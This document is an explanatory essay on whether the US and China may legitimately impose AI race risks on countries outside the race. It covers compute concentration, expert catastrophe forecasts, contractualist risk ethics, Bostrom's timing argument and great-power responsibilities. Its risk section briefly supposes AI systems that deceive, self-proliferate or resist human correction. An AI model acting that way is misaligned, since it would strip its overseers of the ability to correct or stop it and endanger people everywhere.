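# Legitimacy of imposing AI race risks on nations that do not participate

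## The race, the risk and the people exposed to it

The AI race is a competition to build the most powerful artificial intelligence systems, chiefly between the United States and China and between the companies based there. Many of the people building these systems believe the technology could cause harm on a very large scale. Most of the people who would be harmed live in countries that are not competing and were not consulted. Whether the competitors may expose those countries to this risk without consulting them is a question for political philosophy and international law. The most permissive view is that a state needs no one's permission to build what it likes at home, and the most restrictive is that any country in danger may forbid the work. The positions in between are that great powers may take such risks on everyone's behalf, that they owe other countries a say, and that they owe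 them compensation.

A *racing state* is one that directs, funds or deliberately shelters the competition to build the most powerful AI. A *non-participating state*, or *bystander state*, does not compete but is exposed to the harm the competition may cause.

### Who is racing, and why

Computing power is the usual measure of the race, because the largest models need vast numbers of specialised chips, and the United States is far ahead. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including China's domestically made chips. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as the American developers OpenAI and Anthropic combined. China is still a racing state. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a Chinese government that is mobilising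 state power to close the gap while Washington uses regulation to keep it open.

Ownership of AI computing power is more concentrated than its geography. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held an estimated 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. A few firms therefore decide what to train and when to release it, and one or two governments sometimes intervene. Anthropic decided on its own to hold back a model called Mythos, and in June 2026 the US government ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals from two of its models. Washington and Beijing do talk about AI, most recently in Shenzhen in November 2026. But their rivalry has slowed work on an international framework for safe development, as The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* points out. Such a framework might have given other countries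 a say in how AI is developed.

Fear of coming second drives much of the AI race. Harvard International Review's *A Race to Extinction*, written soon after ChatGPT made AI famous, compares the race with the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American policymakers believed that the Soviet Union was deploying nuclear missiles faster than the United States. By the early 1960s it was clear that the United States had been ahead, but the belief had already set off a build-up. Liu and Widder (2026), who doubt how real the AI race is, find a similar reflex in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*. In January 2025, within days of a release by the Chinese startup DeepSeek, the Democratic leader in the US Senate reported talk of AI's "Sputnik moment", a reference to the Soviet satellite of 1957.

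Financial interests also encourage the race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, attended Donald Trump's inauguration and the next day ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the new president that America must win "the AI War". The investor Marc Andreessen has used the fear of Chinese dominance to argue against safety regulation. Peter Slattery of the research group MIT FutureTech said in a University of Queensland release (2026) that labs and governments have "limited incentives to slow down".

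Whether AI companies believe they are in a race matters more to bystanders than whether the race is real, because those that think a rival is close behind will hurry, and hurrying is itself dangerous.

### What could cross a border

*Loss of control* is an outcome in which AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer correct or stop them. Developers train a model on data and judge it by its behaviour rather than writing out its goals, so it may learn something other than what they meant. *Harvard International Review* gives the example of a machine trained to pick strawberries that has learned to pick the nearest red object. The mistake stays hidden until there is a red pepper nearby. A similar mistake in a system able to resist correction could be a catastrophe, and a country that had never trained a model would have no special protection from it. Racing makes this worse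 because it leaves developers less time to find such mistakes.

In *catastrophic misuse*, someone deliberately uses AI to cause mass harm, for example by writing malware that shuts down hospitals or power grids, or by designing a biological weapon. The attacker, the victims and the company that built the model may each be in a different country, which makes it harder to say who imposed the risk. The developer supplied the means, but someone else decided to use it for harm. The line between misuse and loss of control is also blurry in practice. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gives weapons and cyberattacks their own category, for harm that requires a human to use the AI. It puts abilities such as deception and self-proliferation in a separate category, "dangerous capabilities", because these could do mass harm through misuse, through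 an AI's own misdirected goals or by accident.

The race could also lead to *war between the racers*, even without an AI malfunction or criminal misuse. Rhodium Group's analysts expect that as Washington tightens its technology controls, a cornered China will look for leverage elsewhere, possibly in the Taiwan Strait. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). A blockade or battle there would cut off chip supplies to buyers everywhere, and fighting between two nuclear powers could do far worse harm to countries that had no part in the dispute.

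### How likely it is

AI has never caused a global catastrophe, so estimates of the risk rely on people's judgment. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports some of the most recent, from a survey in May and June 2026. AI experts estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of the people alive within a five-year period. Their answers depended heavily on how fast AI progresses. If AI stays a capable assistant to human workers, the median expert put the chance at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If by 2030 it matches or surpasses the best humans across mental and physical tasks, those figures rise to 1%, 5% and 10%. Optimists and pessimists both attributed the higher risk to governments and societies having less time to adapt when progress is faster.

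Saeri and colleagues used a lower threshold for catastrophe and got higher estimates. In late 2025 they surveyed 272 experts over three anonymous rounds, showing each expert the others' reasoning between rounds (the Delphi method). A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses within five years. The panel's average estimate of the probability of catastrophe was 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 16.6% for "competitive dynamics", meaning the race itself and the unsafe releases it encourages. The experts assumed for these estimates that governments and companies carried on as they were. Even with practical safeguards in place, they judged each of the 24 risks on the list more than 5% likely to end in catastrophe.

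Estimates vary most widely on the question of human extinction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that a 2023 survey asked AI researchers how likely AI was to cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5%, but a minority gave very high estimates, which raised the mean to 16.2%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates by well-known individuals that range from effectively zero to near certainty, including 20% from the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and 99.9% from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Dario Amodei, who is taking part in the race as head of Anthropic, has given a 10–25% chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong" for civilisation, as quoted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

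None of these figures is reliable, and more surveys of the same sort would not make them so, because no forecaster has a record of being right about this. The wording of a question can affect the answer more than the respondent's knowledge does. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a case in which two ways of asking when AI could do human work produced median dates more than 69 years apart. Probabilities of disaster look just as unreliable. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that at a Harvard event in March 2026 about a book that predicts extinction, the audience's median estimate rose from around 50% to 70%, although the talk had not changed the risk itself by that much. The audience had also chosen to come, which is one reason its initial estimate was so much higher than the researchers'.

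The estimates also often measure different things. Some refer to extinction and others to a permanent loss of control over the future, and many give no date. Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as summaries of expert belief, not real-world frequencies, and warn that small changes to their scale could move a risk across the 10% threshold. The estimates still support the modest conclusion that informed people, including some who are building the technology, do not consider the danger negligible and expect faster development to increase it.

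### Who stands outside

Of the world's roughly 8.3 billion people, about 1.4 billion live in China and about 350 million in the United States. That leaves roughly 6.5 billion, nearly four in five, outside the two main states in the AI race.

If a catastrophe killed a tenth of humanity evenly across the globe, about 650 million of the dead would come from countries outside the race. The median expert estimate of the chance of such a catastrophe this century is eight percentage points higher under rapid AI progress than under slow progress. Multiplying the two gives a crude estimate of about 52 million extra expected deaths in those countries. This estimate has all the weaknesses of the forecast, and not all of the increase should be attributed to the race, since AI might advance quickly without one. But even a tenth of that number would be a great many lives to risk on other people's behalf.

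Among these countries, the closest to the race are those that supply parts or host machinery. Taiwan makes the chips, and Epoch AI reads trade data as consistent with more than $3 billion worth of chips being smuggled into China through Malaysia. Such a position can give a state less power than it seems to. A state can have a data centre within its borders, for example, and no power over what the owner trains there. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) compares the policies and industrial positions of 47 countries and territories, and separates what a country's own firms do from what happens on its soil. Swiss companies have links to nine positions in the supply chain, only one of which is on Swiss territory, while Vietnam has one position through its firms and four on its land. Liu and Turobov stress that neither kind of link amounts to government control.

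In states further from the race, people only use the technology. *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* (GZERO Media, 2026) counts users in nearly 150 countries, while the United States and China largely control the underlying infrastructure. In some places, even access is limited. Munga (2026), in *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa*, argues that African developers choose between American and Chinese models based on what they can afford and obtain. Their position may be improving. Dhanani (2026), in *Beyond the U.S.-China Binary*, sees countries of the Global South gaining new options as China, India and the Gulf states widen what they offer. A wider choice of suppliers is worth having, but it gives customers no say in how much risk the leading developers take.

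Staying out of the AI race does little to protect a country from its risks. Having few AI users would not protect a country from an engineered virus, and a poor health system would make the harm worse. Countries that use AI heavily have more to lose from a cyberattack, but they also get more of AI's benefits. The experts in Saeri and colleagues' study judged AI users and the public to be the most vulnerable to AI risks, and developers and governments the most responsible for dealing with them. Saeri and colleagues call this a form of moral hazard, because those who could reduce the danger would not suffer most from it.

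In *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, an essay for TIME magazine, Vashistha (2026) objects to this imbalance on political grounds. According to the summary in Newsroom America's *TIME Essay Warns AI Race Leaves Most of the World Behind* (2026), the essay argues that AI is entering schools, hospitals and government offices everywhere, but decisions about safety standards and whose values the models reflect are made largely elsewhere. The essay draws partly on a study of more than 10,000 researchers who published at a leading AI conference in 2025, three-quarters of whom had employers in the United States or China. Vashistha concludes that the billions of people outside the two countries deserve a say in what AI is for and how it is governed. This complaint is broader than one about catastrophe, because it would stand even if AI were perfectly safe.

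### Good reasons and the standing to decide

*Risk imposition* means exposing someone else to a chance of harm they did not choose, whether or not the harm happens. A driver who races through a village at night imposes a risk on the people asleep there, even if the car hits nobody.

Suppose an old gas boiler heats a block of twelve flats. One resident, a heating engineer, correctly judges that a new boiler would be safer and cheaper, and that replacing the old one carries only a slight chance of a leak. One night she replaces it without telling anybody, and nothing goes wrong. Her decision was *justified*, because good reasons supported it. Her neighbours can accept this and still object that the decision was not hers to make. Their objection concerns *legitimacy*, the standing to decide for others. A decision can also be legitimate but poor, as when the residents' association gives proper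 notice, holds a vote and picks a worse boiler.

Emergencies make it less clear when someone needs permission to act. If the engineer had smelled gas, few people would have wanted her to wait for a meeting. The size of the risk matters too, since nobody asks the neighbours before boiling a kettle. Much of the dispute over the AI race is about whether it resembles the gas leak, the kettle or the boiler. An American official who argues that the world will be safer if the United States wins the race is giving a reason for the decision to race. It may be a good reason, but a Kenyan could accept it and still ask who authorised the United States to decide for Kenya.

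People who press that question may want a veto, a voice or redress. In the block of flats, a *veto* would mean that the work could not go ahead unless every household agreed. *Voice* would mean that the engineer had to tell the others, listen to them and take their views into account, though no single household could stop her. *Redress* would mean that she afterwards owed them the cost of a ruined ceiling if the pipe leaked, or perhaps an apology for the night they spent at risk if it did not. Between states, Vashistha's demand for a say is a claim to voice. The United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance offers a limited version of it, because governments can speak there but cannot halt a training run.

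A government can make one of these claims without accepting the others. It might not claim a veto over American or Chinese laboratories, because it would not want its neighbours to have one over its own nuclear reactors. It could still insist on being told about dangerous training runs in advance. Another government might care little about consultation, because it expects to be ignored, but want a binding promise of compensation for any harm.

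## The case for racing without asking anyone's leave

A racing state could deny other countries a veto, a voice and redress. The bluntest justification would be sovereignty, which France invoked when it tested nuclear weapons in the Pacific. But appealing to sovereignty alone only restates the claim that the decision belongs to the racing state. A stronger defence has to show that foreigners have no complaint serious enough to make their permission necessary. It might do so by arguing that ordinary life is full of risks nobody agreed to, that AI may improve everyone's prospects, that people die while the technology is delayed, and that a rival may build it anyway.

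### The risks of ordinary life

Almost everything people do puts somebody else at risk. A driver's brakes can fail, and a faulty toaster can burn down the flat next door. If each person had a strict right not to be put at risk, nobody could do such ordinary things without asking the neighbours. Philosophers call this objection the *problem of paralysis*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk gives the example of a town where every resident could stop every other resident from driving through, so nobody could drive. The same problem would arise between countries. If Kenya could veto American AI laboratories because they endanger Kenyans, Uganda could veto flights from Nairobi on the same grounds.

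The natural fix is to forbid only the larger risks. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) looked for such a cutoff by considering whether to multiply a harm's probability by its severity and treat anything above a fixed value as a violation of rights. But in the natural-rights tradition he worked in, even stealing a penny violates someone's rights, so there is no smallest harm from which to derive that value. A defender of racing can fairly ask why AI should be forbidden as too risky when nobody knows how to set the cutoff.

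Nozick thought some cases were clear even though the line is blurred. Almost everyone drives, and a person who is forbidden to drive is at a serious disadvantage. An unusually dangerous manufacturing process is rare, and neighbours who stop a factory owner from using one don't have to compensate the owner for the lost profit. Building the most powerful AI looks more like the factory case, since only a handful of firms do it and most countries manage without doing so.

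Everyday risks are also mutual. Nozick discusses the legal scholar Charles Fried's suggestion that people would agree to a pool of normal risks, in which each person may endanger others slightly and allows them to do the same. The AI race has no such exchange, because nothing Kenya does exposes Americans to a comparable danger. A defender of racing could reply that the pool should cover all technologies together, and that Kenyans have benefited from American medicines and Chinese solar panels. That may be right, but the defence then depends on how much Kenyans benefit from AI rather than on how ordinary the risk is.

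Somebody also has to judge whether an activity is worth its dangers. Nozick points out that a railway may threaten passers-by as much as a forced game of Russian roulette with enough empty chambers. Societies permit the railway because it is valuable. Nozick adds that where there is no government, nobody is entitled to make that judgement for everyone. States are in roughly this position towards one another. The problem of paralysis therefore rules out a strict right against risk, but it does not entitle the racing state to decide for everyone that its race is worth the danger. It is also compatible with a weaker right, defended by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, that good enough reasons can override.

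### Better prospects for everyone

A racing state might say that it has such reasons, because the gamble is a good one even for people who did not choose it. *Contractualists* are the philosophers best placed to support this claim. They follow T. M. Scanlon in asking whether anyone could reasonably reject a rule permitting an action. Each person may object only on their own behalf, and the heaviest individual burden counts most. So it would be wrong to kill one man to spare ten million people a slight discomfort, because none of them has an objection as strong as his.

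Contractualists disagree about whether to assess objections to a risk from before or after the outcome is known. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, illustrates this with Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies but lives under a flight path. Ten million people live as he does, and each has a one-in-a-million chance over a lifetime of severe injury from falling aircraft parts. *Ex ante* contractualists consider each person's prospects beforehand. Jeb can then object only to a one-in-a-million chance of injury, which weighs less than what a traveller would lose if nobody could fly. *Ex post* contractualists consider the harms that can be expected to result. Falling parts will injure about ten people, each of whom can object to the full injury. No traveller would lose as much by not flying, so flying would have to be prohibited.

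Grounding every aircraft seems absurd, which critics of the ex post view treat as a strong reason to prefer the ex ante view. But *The Luckless and the Doomed. Contractualism on Justified Risk-Imposition* defends ex post contractualism as a live option, and Endörfer objects that the ex ante view cannot explain why anyone should compensate Jeb. The ex ante view still has an obvious appeal for defenders of racing. It is most persuasive when a risk improves the prospects of everyone exposed to it, as a vaccine does when it is less dangerous than the disease. If AI were like that, each Kenyan would have a selfish reason to welcome the race.

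The ex post view may be a weaker objection to the AI race than it first appears. Each person under the flight paths runs a separate risk, so some of them are practically certain to suffer, whereas an AI catastrophe that killed everyone would be a single event. If its probability were 5%, it would most likely harm nobody, and Endörfer allows that even ex post contractualists might discount a harm that is not foreseeable in his sense. They could not discount smaller harms in this way. If enough capable models are in circulation, somebody will probably die when an AI-assisted attack shuts down a hospital, and ex post contractualists would have to give that person's objection its full weight.

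The size of the risk gives ex ante contractualists reason to hesitate as well. The Forecasting Research Institute's median estimate for 2050 under rapid AI progress is a 5% chance that more than a tenth of humanity dies. If the danger is spread evenly, each person faces at least a 0.5% chance of death, which is 5,000 times Jeb's lifetime risk of injury. It can be rational to run a risk of that size, but only for something very valuable.

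### Who gains from the gamble

How valuable AI would have to be is partly a matter of arithmetic. Let *b* be a person's risk of dying in the next ten years without advanced AI, *f* the share of that risk that AI would remove, and *p* the chance of a catastrophe that kills the person. If the world takes the gamble, the person either dies in the catastrophe or survives it and faces whatever ordinary risk remains. The total risk is *p* + (1 − *p*) × *b*(1 − *f*). This is lower than *b* only if

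*p* < *bf* / (1 − *b*(1 − *f*)).

With an illustrative value of 5% for *b*, if AI would remove half of that risk, the gamble is worth taking as long as the chance of catastrophe is below about 2.6%. If AI would remove only a tenth of it, the limit falls to about 0.5%.

Access to the benefits matters because, over a short period, the limit is close to *b* multiplied by *f*. Someone who gets a fifth of the benefit can accept only about a fifth of the danger that someone who gets all of it can. The benefits are also much harder to deliver than the harm. A new cancer drug reaches a patient only through a clinic that can afford it and a doctor who knows how to use it, while an engineered virus can spread without clinics or doctors. People in poor countries could therefore face all of the danger, *p*, but get only a small share, *f*, of the benefits.

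These limits are for a catastrophe that kills everyone. If it killed one person in ten at random, each person's chance of dying in it would be a tenth as large, and the limits on the chance of catastrophe would rise to about 26% and 5%. This helps the case for racing, although survivors might not get the medical benefits included in the calculation.

An ex ante contractualist might permit the race even though it worsens some bystanders' prospects. Suppose *p* is 1%, and compare an American for whom AI would remove half of a 5% risk of death with a Kenyan for whom it would remove a tenth of the same risk. The gamble lowers the American's risk by 1.5 percentage points, to about 3.5%, and raises the Kenyan's by half a point, to about 5.5%. The American's complaint if the gamble were forbidden would therefore be stronger than the Kenyan's if it were allowed. The Kenyan stands to lose more than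 the American stands to gain only when *p* exceeds about 1.6%.

But a contractualist must compare a rule with all the alternatives, not only with never building AI. The Americans could have most of the same cures from slower and safer development. Compared with that, racing gives them the cures a few years earlier and adds the chance of catastrophe that comes from hurrying. Both the benefit and the risk are therefore smaller than they would be if the only alternative were never building AI.

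Lengthening the horizon has the opposite effect and makes the gamble look far better, as these illustrative limits on *p* show:

| Risk of death without AI (*b*) | AI removes half of it | AI removes a tenth of it |
|---|---|---|
| 5%, over ten years | 2.6% | 0.5% |
| 50%, over several decades | 33% | 9% |
| 90%, over most of a lifetime | 82% | 47% |

The longer period includes more of the ordinary deaths that AI might prevent. It also gives new medicine time to reach poorer countries, which would raise *f*. But the bottom row is suspect. Nearly everyone dies within a long enough period, so almost any improvement seems to justify almost any gamble. The calculation also ignores when people die, so it treats a death at thirty in a catastrophe as no worse than a death at eighty from heart disease. Over long periods it makes more sense to count years of life.

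### The deaths that delay allows

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose earlier work helped make AI risk a serious subject, now argues for haste by counting the years of life it could save. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) thinks that building superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, is more like risky surgery on a patient who will die without it than like Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure the diseases and ageing that kill most of them, so a decision to wait also affects who lives.

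His simplest calculation assumes that people have 40 years left on average. If medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would rise to about 1,400 years. Launching superintelligence with a probability *x* of killing everyone would then increase expected lifespan if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any *x* below 97%. If AI added only 20 years, launching it would still increase expected lifespan for any *x* below one third.

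Developers can usually make the technology safer by waiting, so Bostrom does not conclude that they should launch at a 97% risk. His more elaborate models weigh the safety gained in each year against the people who die in it, and the best delay is usually a few years or less. Its length depends heavily on the death rate. The basic timing model assumes that 2.5% of people die each year, which corresponds to an average of 40 remaining years if age makes no difference. In reality about 170,000 people die each day, or about 0.75% of the world's population a year. If the initial risk is 20% and safety work reduces it by a tenth every year, Bostrom's formula gives a best delay of about eight months at the 2.5% death rate and more than eleven years at 0.75%. The lower rate understates deaths over a long wait, because the people now alive will grow older, but on these assumptions the best delay is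 still years rather than months.

One version of the argument concerns bystanders directly. Bostrom reasons that the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and more to gain, so anyone who gives priority to the worst off should want superintelligence sooner. Poor countries have younger populations, but he finds that this does not make up for their shorter life expectancy. If he is right, rich critics who want to slow AI down on behalf of the global poor may be arguing against the poor's interests.

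This argument depends on whether the poor receive the treatment. Bostrom notes that citizens of the leading country may benefit more than others but sets the question aside, though it is central for a bystander. Someone with 40 years left who gains 1,400 years can accept a 97% risk, but someone who gains only two can accept less than 5%. A racing state that relied on this argument would need a credible plan for getting the medicine to Kenya, and winning the race would not by itself provide one.

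The models also consider only people alive today. Bostrom deliberately leaves out future generations, whose existence would make extinction a far greater loss, and he writes that his analysis does not by itself support any policy. A critic in the LessWrong discussion of the paper expected people to use it to argue for acceleration anyway, even though the critic thought the calculation assumed away almost every moral and practical problem. Binder (2021) found in an earlier timing model, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more risk. If so, the people in charge of a race may want to launch before it is in other people's interests.

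A case for speed is also different from a case for racing. Bostrom roughly advises moving quickly until the technology exists and then pausing before using it widely, because researchers can make safety progress fastest when they have the finished system to study. The easiest way to pause is for a leading developer to use its lead to take precautions. A close race leaves the leader very little time to do this, and Bostrom acknowledges that fierce competition reduces the scope for such a pause.

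His surgery comparison also doesn't address who has the right to decide. A heart patient decides for himself whether to have the operation, but in the AI race two countries are deciding whether every other country takes the risk.

### A rival would build it anyway

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI at least as capable as the best humans at every kind of mental work. If China will build it whatever the United States does, most of the danger already exists, and American restraint would do little for Kenya. Restraint might even leave Kenya worse off, if a government that Kenyans like less ended up controlling the technology. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out this argument before rejecting it. According to the argument, if a rival is racing anyway, joining in raises the risk only slightly and substantially reduces the chance that the rival gains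 a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. Bostrom's list of ways a pause could fail includes a related danger, that work may move to less scrupulous developers or less cooperative states.

But China can say the same about the United States. If two factories each discharge enough poison into a lake to kill all the fish, each owner can truthfully say that the fish would have died anyway. If that excused them both, nobody would be responsible for the dead fish. Nozick discussed a similar problem, in which many actions are each too small to cause alarm but together create a serious danger. He thought banning all of them would be too strict, since some could continue harmlessly. But there are only two main racing states, and neither one's contribution is small.

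Even a small increase in risk can mean many expected deaths when so many people are exposed. Suppose, for illustration, that a rival's programme alone carries a 5% chance of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, and that a second racer raises the chance to 6%. About 650 million of those killed would be from outside the racing states, so the extra percentage point adds 6.5 million expected deaths among their populations. No government would call a domestic programme with that expected toll harmless because another programme was five times worse.

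The claim that the rival will race regardless is also doubtful, and it is the main target of Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's criticism. Advocates of racing see the situation as a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. For example, mutual restraint might be worth 3 to each state and mutual racing 2, while a state that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the value of mutual racing to 1, because of the dangers it creates, and the value of racing alone to 3, because they doubt that the winner could really dominate everyone else. A state whose rival holds back then gains nothing by racing. The numbers only show an order of preference, but under the revised payoffs each state should try to convince the other that it will hold back, and racing would convince the other of the opposite.

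Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion from the racers' own assumptions. If superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, a rival has reason to attack the data centres before the project succeeds. The advantage would be decisive only if the AI's abilities grew extremely fast, which is also when people are most likely to lose control of it. A state that believed all this would prefer mutual restraint and would race only because it expected others to. Katzke and Futerman call this a *trust dilemma* and recommend inspections to resolve it. Their argument depends on these assumptions, so it has less force against someone who expects AI to bring a gradual economic lead, though such a person also has less reason to fear coming second.

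A defender of racing can still argue from the case in which the rival is certain to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on that case. Their revised figures for it value racing at 1 and holding back at 0, although they suspect that some of the catastrophes a race might cause would be worse than losing it. In 2025 they dismissed the case as unrealistic, partly because they thought that no race to AGI had begun, citing low government investment and researchers who still moved freely between countries. That evidence is weaker now, as Washington's order cutting foreigners off from two of Anthropic's models shows, and a rival's determination to race is easier to believe in. But that determination is still not fixed, because each government's plans depend partly on what it expects the other to do.

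The race also makes each rival's work more dangerous. It leaves less time to find mistakes, and tests that reveal a danger are of little use to a developer that cannot stop without falling behind. The leader also helps its rivals catch up. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that rivals can learn from a leading model's answers and that AI companies cannot reliably prevent a well-resourced state from stealing the model itself. An American breakthrough may therefore hasten the Chinese system that was supposed to justify pursuing it.

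These are all payoffs to the two racing states. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask whether racing serves a nation's own interests, and Katzke and Futerman ask whether it makes a state more secure. A government that followed their reasoning perfectly could still accept too much risk, because most of the people a global catastrophe might kill live outside both countries.

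## The case that great powers may take risks on others' behalf

A state in the AI race can admit that other countries have a stake in the decision and still claim the right to make it for them. The world has long relied on a few powerful governments to manage some of its gravest dangers, and has given them privileges in return. If AI is such a danger, the United States and China may be entitled to run some risk on behalf of countries like Kenya while they manage it.

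### Rights that come with duties

*Special responsibilities* are duties, with accompanying rights, that some states have because of their power and that other states recognise. The classic account is Hedley Bull's *The Great Powers and International Order* (1977). For Bull, a great power must have a first-rate army, and other states and its own leaders and people must see it as having a right to help settle questions that affect world peace and a duty to adjust its own policies for that purpose. Nazi Germany had the army, but Bull would not call it a great power in the full sense, because neither its leaders nor anyone else saw it as having these rights and duties.

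Great powers do this work mainly by managing their relations with each other, for example by heading off crises and keeping wars from spreading. Bull knew that the arrangement was unequal, but he thought it could still be legitimate if enough other states accepted it. Forty years on, according to *Bull's Political Vision* (2017), scholars still valued his recognition that great powers can undermine world order as well as sustain it. By 1980 Bull was asking whether the United States and the Soviet Union had become "great irresponsibles".

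*Special Responsibilities* (Bukovansky, Clark, Eckersley and colleagues, 2012) treats special responsibilities as a middle position between equal duties for every state and a system in which power settles everything. Equal duties would require small states to do work that only large ones can do, while a system based on power alone would leave the strong with no duties. The book examines nuclear proliferation, climate change and global finance. In all three, governments gave some states special responsibilities but kept disagreeing about who owed what. American power also varied a good deal across these fields, so a state that leads in one cannot assume that others will follow it in another.

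The United Nations Charter of 1945 made the idea law. UN members give the Security Council the main responsibility for peace and agree that it "acts on their behalf". China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States have permanent seats, and any of them can veto a substantive decision. The founders wanted the strongest states inside the organisation because nobody else could enforce its rules. But a decision needs nine of the fifteen votes, so the five cannot authorise anything without the support of at least four of the ten elected members.

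The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is more openly a bargain. It allows for five nuclear-weapon states, those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts international inspections to verify this. In return, these members get access to civilian nuclear technology, and Article VI requires all members to negotiate in good faith towards an end to the arms race and nuclear disarmament. Almost every country has joined, although India, Israel and Pakistan never did.

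### The argument for AI

The argument starts from the fact that an AI catastrophe could reach everyone, so somebody has to prevent it. The United States and China can inspect models and switch off data centres on their own territory, but Kenya has no such power over a model or data centre in Texas. Prevention also involves taking some risk, because researchers learn how a powerful system fails partly by building one and testing it. Asking nearly 200 governments for permission would let any of them demand concessions in return for consent, while less careful developers caught up. The leading states may therefore take whatever risks prevention requires.

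This argument has some support because great powers would share the danger. Thomas Greminger, who directs the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, writes in *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026) that "no responsible country wants to unleash catastrophic risk". An American president who protects Americans from an engineered virus will probably protect Kenyans too. But American and Kenyan interests overlap only partly, because Kenyans can expect fewer of the benefits that might make the danger worth accepting.

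Anthropic's Dario Amodei has proposed a version led by democracies. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he wanted a coalition of democracies to secure a lead in powerful AI, keep key chips from its adversaries and share the benefits with countries that supported it. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* of June 2026 keeps the coalition and adds domestic rules, under which governments would require independent tests of the most powerful models and could block any that posed an unacceptable risk. In a critique for the Toda Peace Institute, *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, Ryan (2026) points out that countries outside the coalition would have little part in this plan. Universal participation is a long-term hope, and developing countries appear once, as recipients of benefits the coalition might choose to share.

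China presents itself as a developing country that speaks up for the others. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative called for developing countries to have a greater voice, and in 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping them build up their own AI, with more than 140 co-sponsors. By co-sponsoring it, governments supported training and access to technology, but they did not authorise China to risk a catastrophe on their behalf.

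American officials talk less about acting for others and more about winning. Greminger quotes Donald Trump as saying in July 2026 that "America's goal must be to dominate the future". The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, came closer to Bull's language in November, when he spoke of reconciling competition with "the responsibilities of leadership" (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026).

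### From ability to authority

Even if the United States and China are the only states able to manage the danger, that alone does not give them the authority to decide for others. The philosopher David Estlund calls the step from knowing best to being in charge the *expert/boss fallacy*, and his reply to anyone who takes it is "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" The heating engineer who replaced her neighbours' boiler had no answer to that question. Knowing more about boilers than her neighbours gave them a good reason to hire her, but it did not give her the right to make the decision for them.

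An emergency can justify taking risks on others' behalf without their consent. If a ferry's captain collapses in a storm and only one passenger can steer, she may take the wheel without a vote. Her authority lasts until others can help decide, and it covers bringing the boat to harbour but not racing another ferry through the storm.

Being able to prevent harm supports a duty to prevent it more easily than it supports a right to make decisions for others. The strongest swimmer on a beach may have a duty to rescue a drowning child, but she does not get to decide who goes into the water. Similarly, American and Chinese control over the leading laboratories gives both governments a strong duty to supervise them. That control does not by itself show that the two governments may also decide how much danger everyone else should live with.

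The two governments also need more help from other countries than the argument assumes, which weakens the claim that only they can perform the task. The United States has needed help controlling chip sales to China from Taiwan and from the Netherlands, where the company ASML makes the machines that print the chips. Inspecting data centres abroad would depend on the host countries' cooperation.

### Whether others have to agree

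A defender who drops the talk of authority and says only that great powers have always done as they liked gives up the claim to legitimacy, which is the only thing that separates the great-power argument from an appeal to force. Bull's theory has trouble keeping the two apart. A critic in E-International Relations objects that when great powers deal with small states, Bull's international society becomes indistinguishable from a world in which material strength decides everything. Ian Clark, who co-wrote *Special Responsibilities*, starts his reply from Bull's point that great powers shape international society but could not exist as great powers without it. They have that status only because other states treat them as having it.

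If that is right, a government cannot appoint itself to take risks on others' behalf. In *Review of Special Responsibilities*, Stephen Walt recalls former US secretary of state Madeleine Albright's claim that America is entitled to lead because it "sees further than others do". Walt notes that governments sometimes make such claims to win support at home for a costly action abroad, and sometimes to escape rules they expect weaker states to follow.

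Recognition can also be grudging. Many smaller states disliked the great powers' veto in 1945 but accepted it because they would otherwise have had no United Nations. Consent under that pressure carries less weight than free consent, but it carries some, because the smaller states could read the terms and got votes in the new organisation. Recognition can also come after the great powers have begun to act. Washington and Moscow drafted the Non-Proliferation Treaty largely between themselves and presented identical texts in 1967. Other countries then bargained over the drafts and secured the disarmament article. A defender of the AI race could fairly say that the United States and China are still at the drafting stage, but this defence works only if they eventually produce a text that others can amend.

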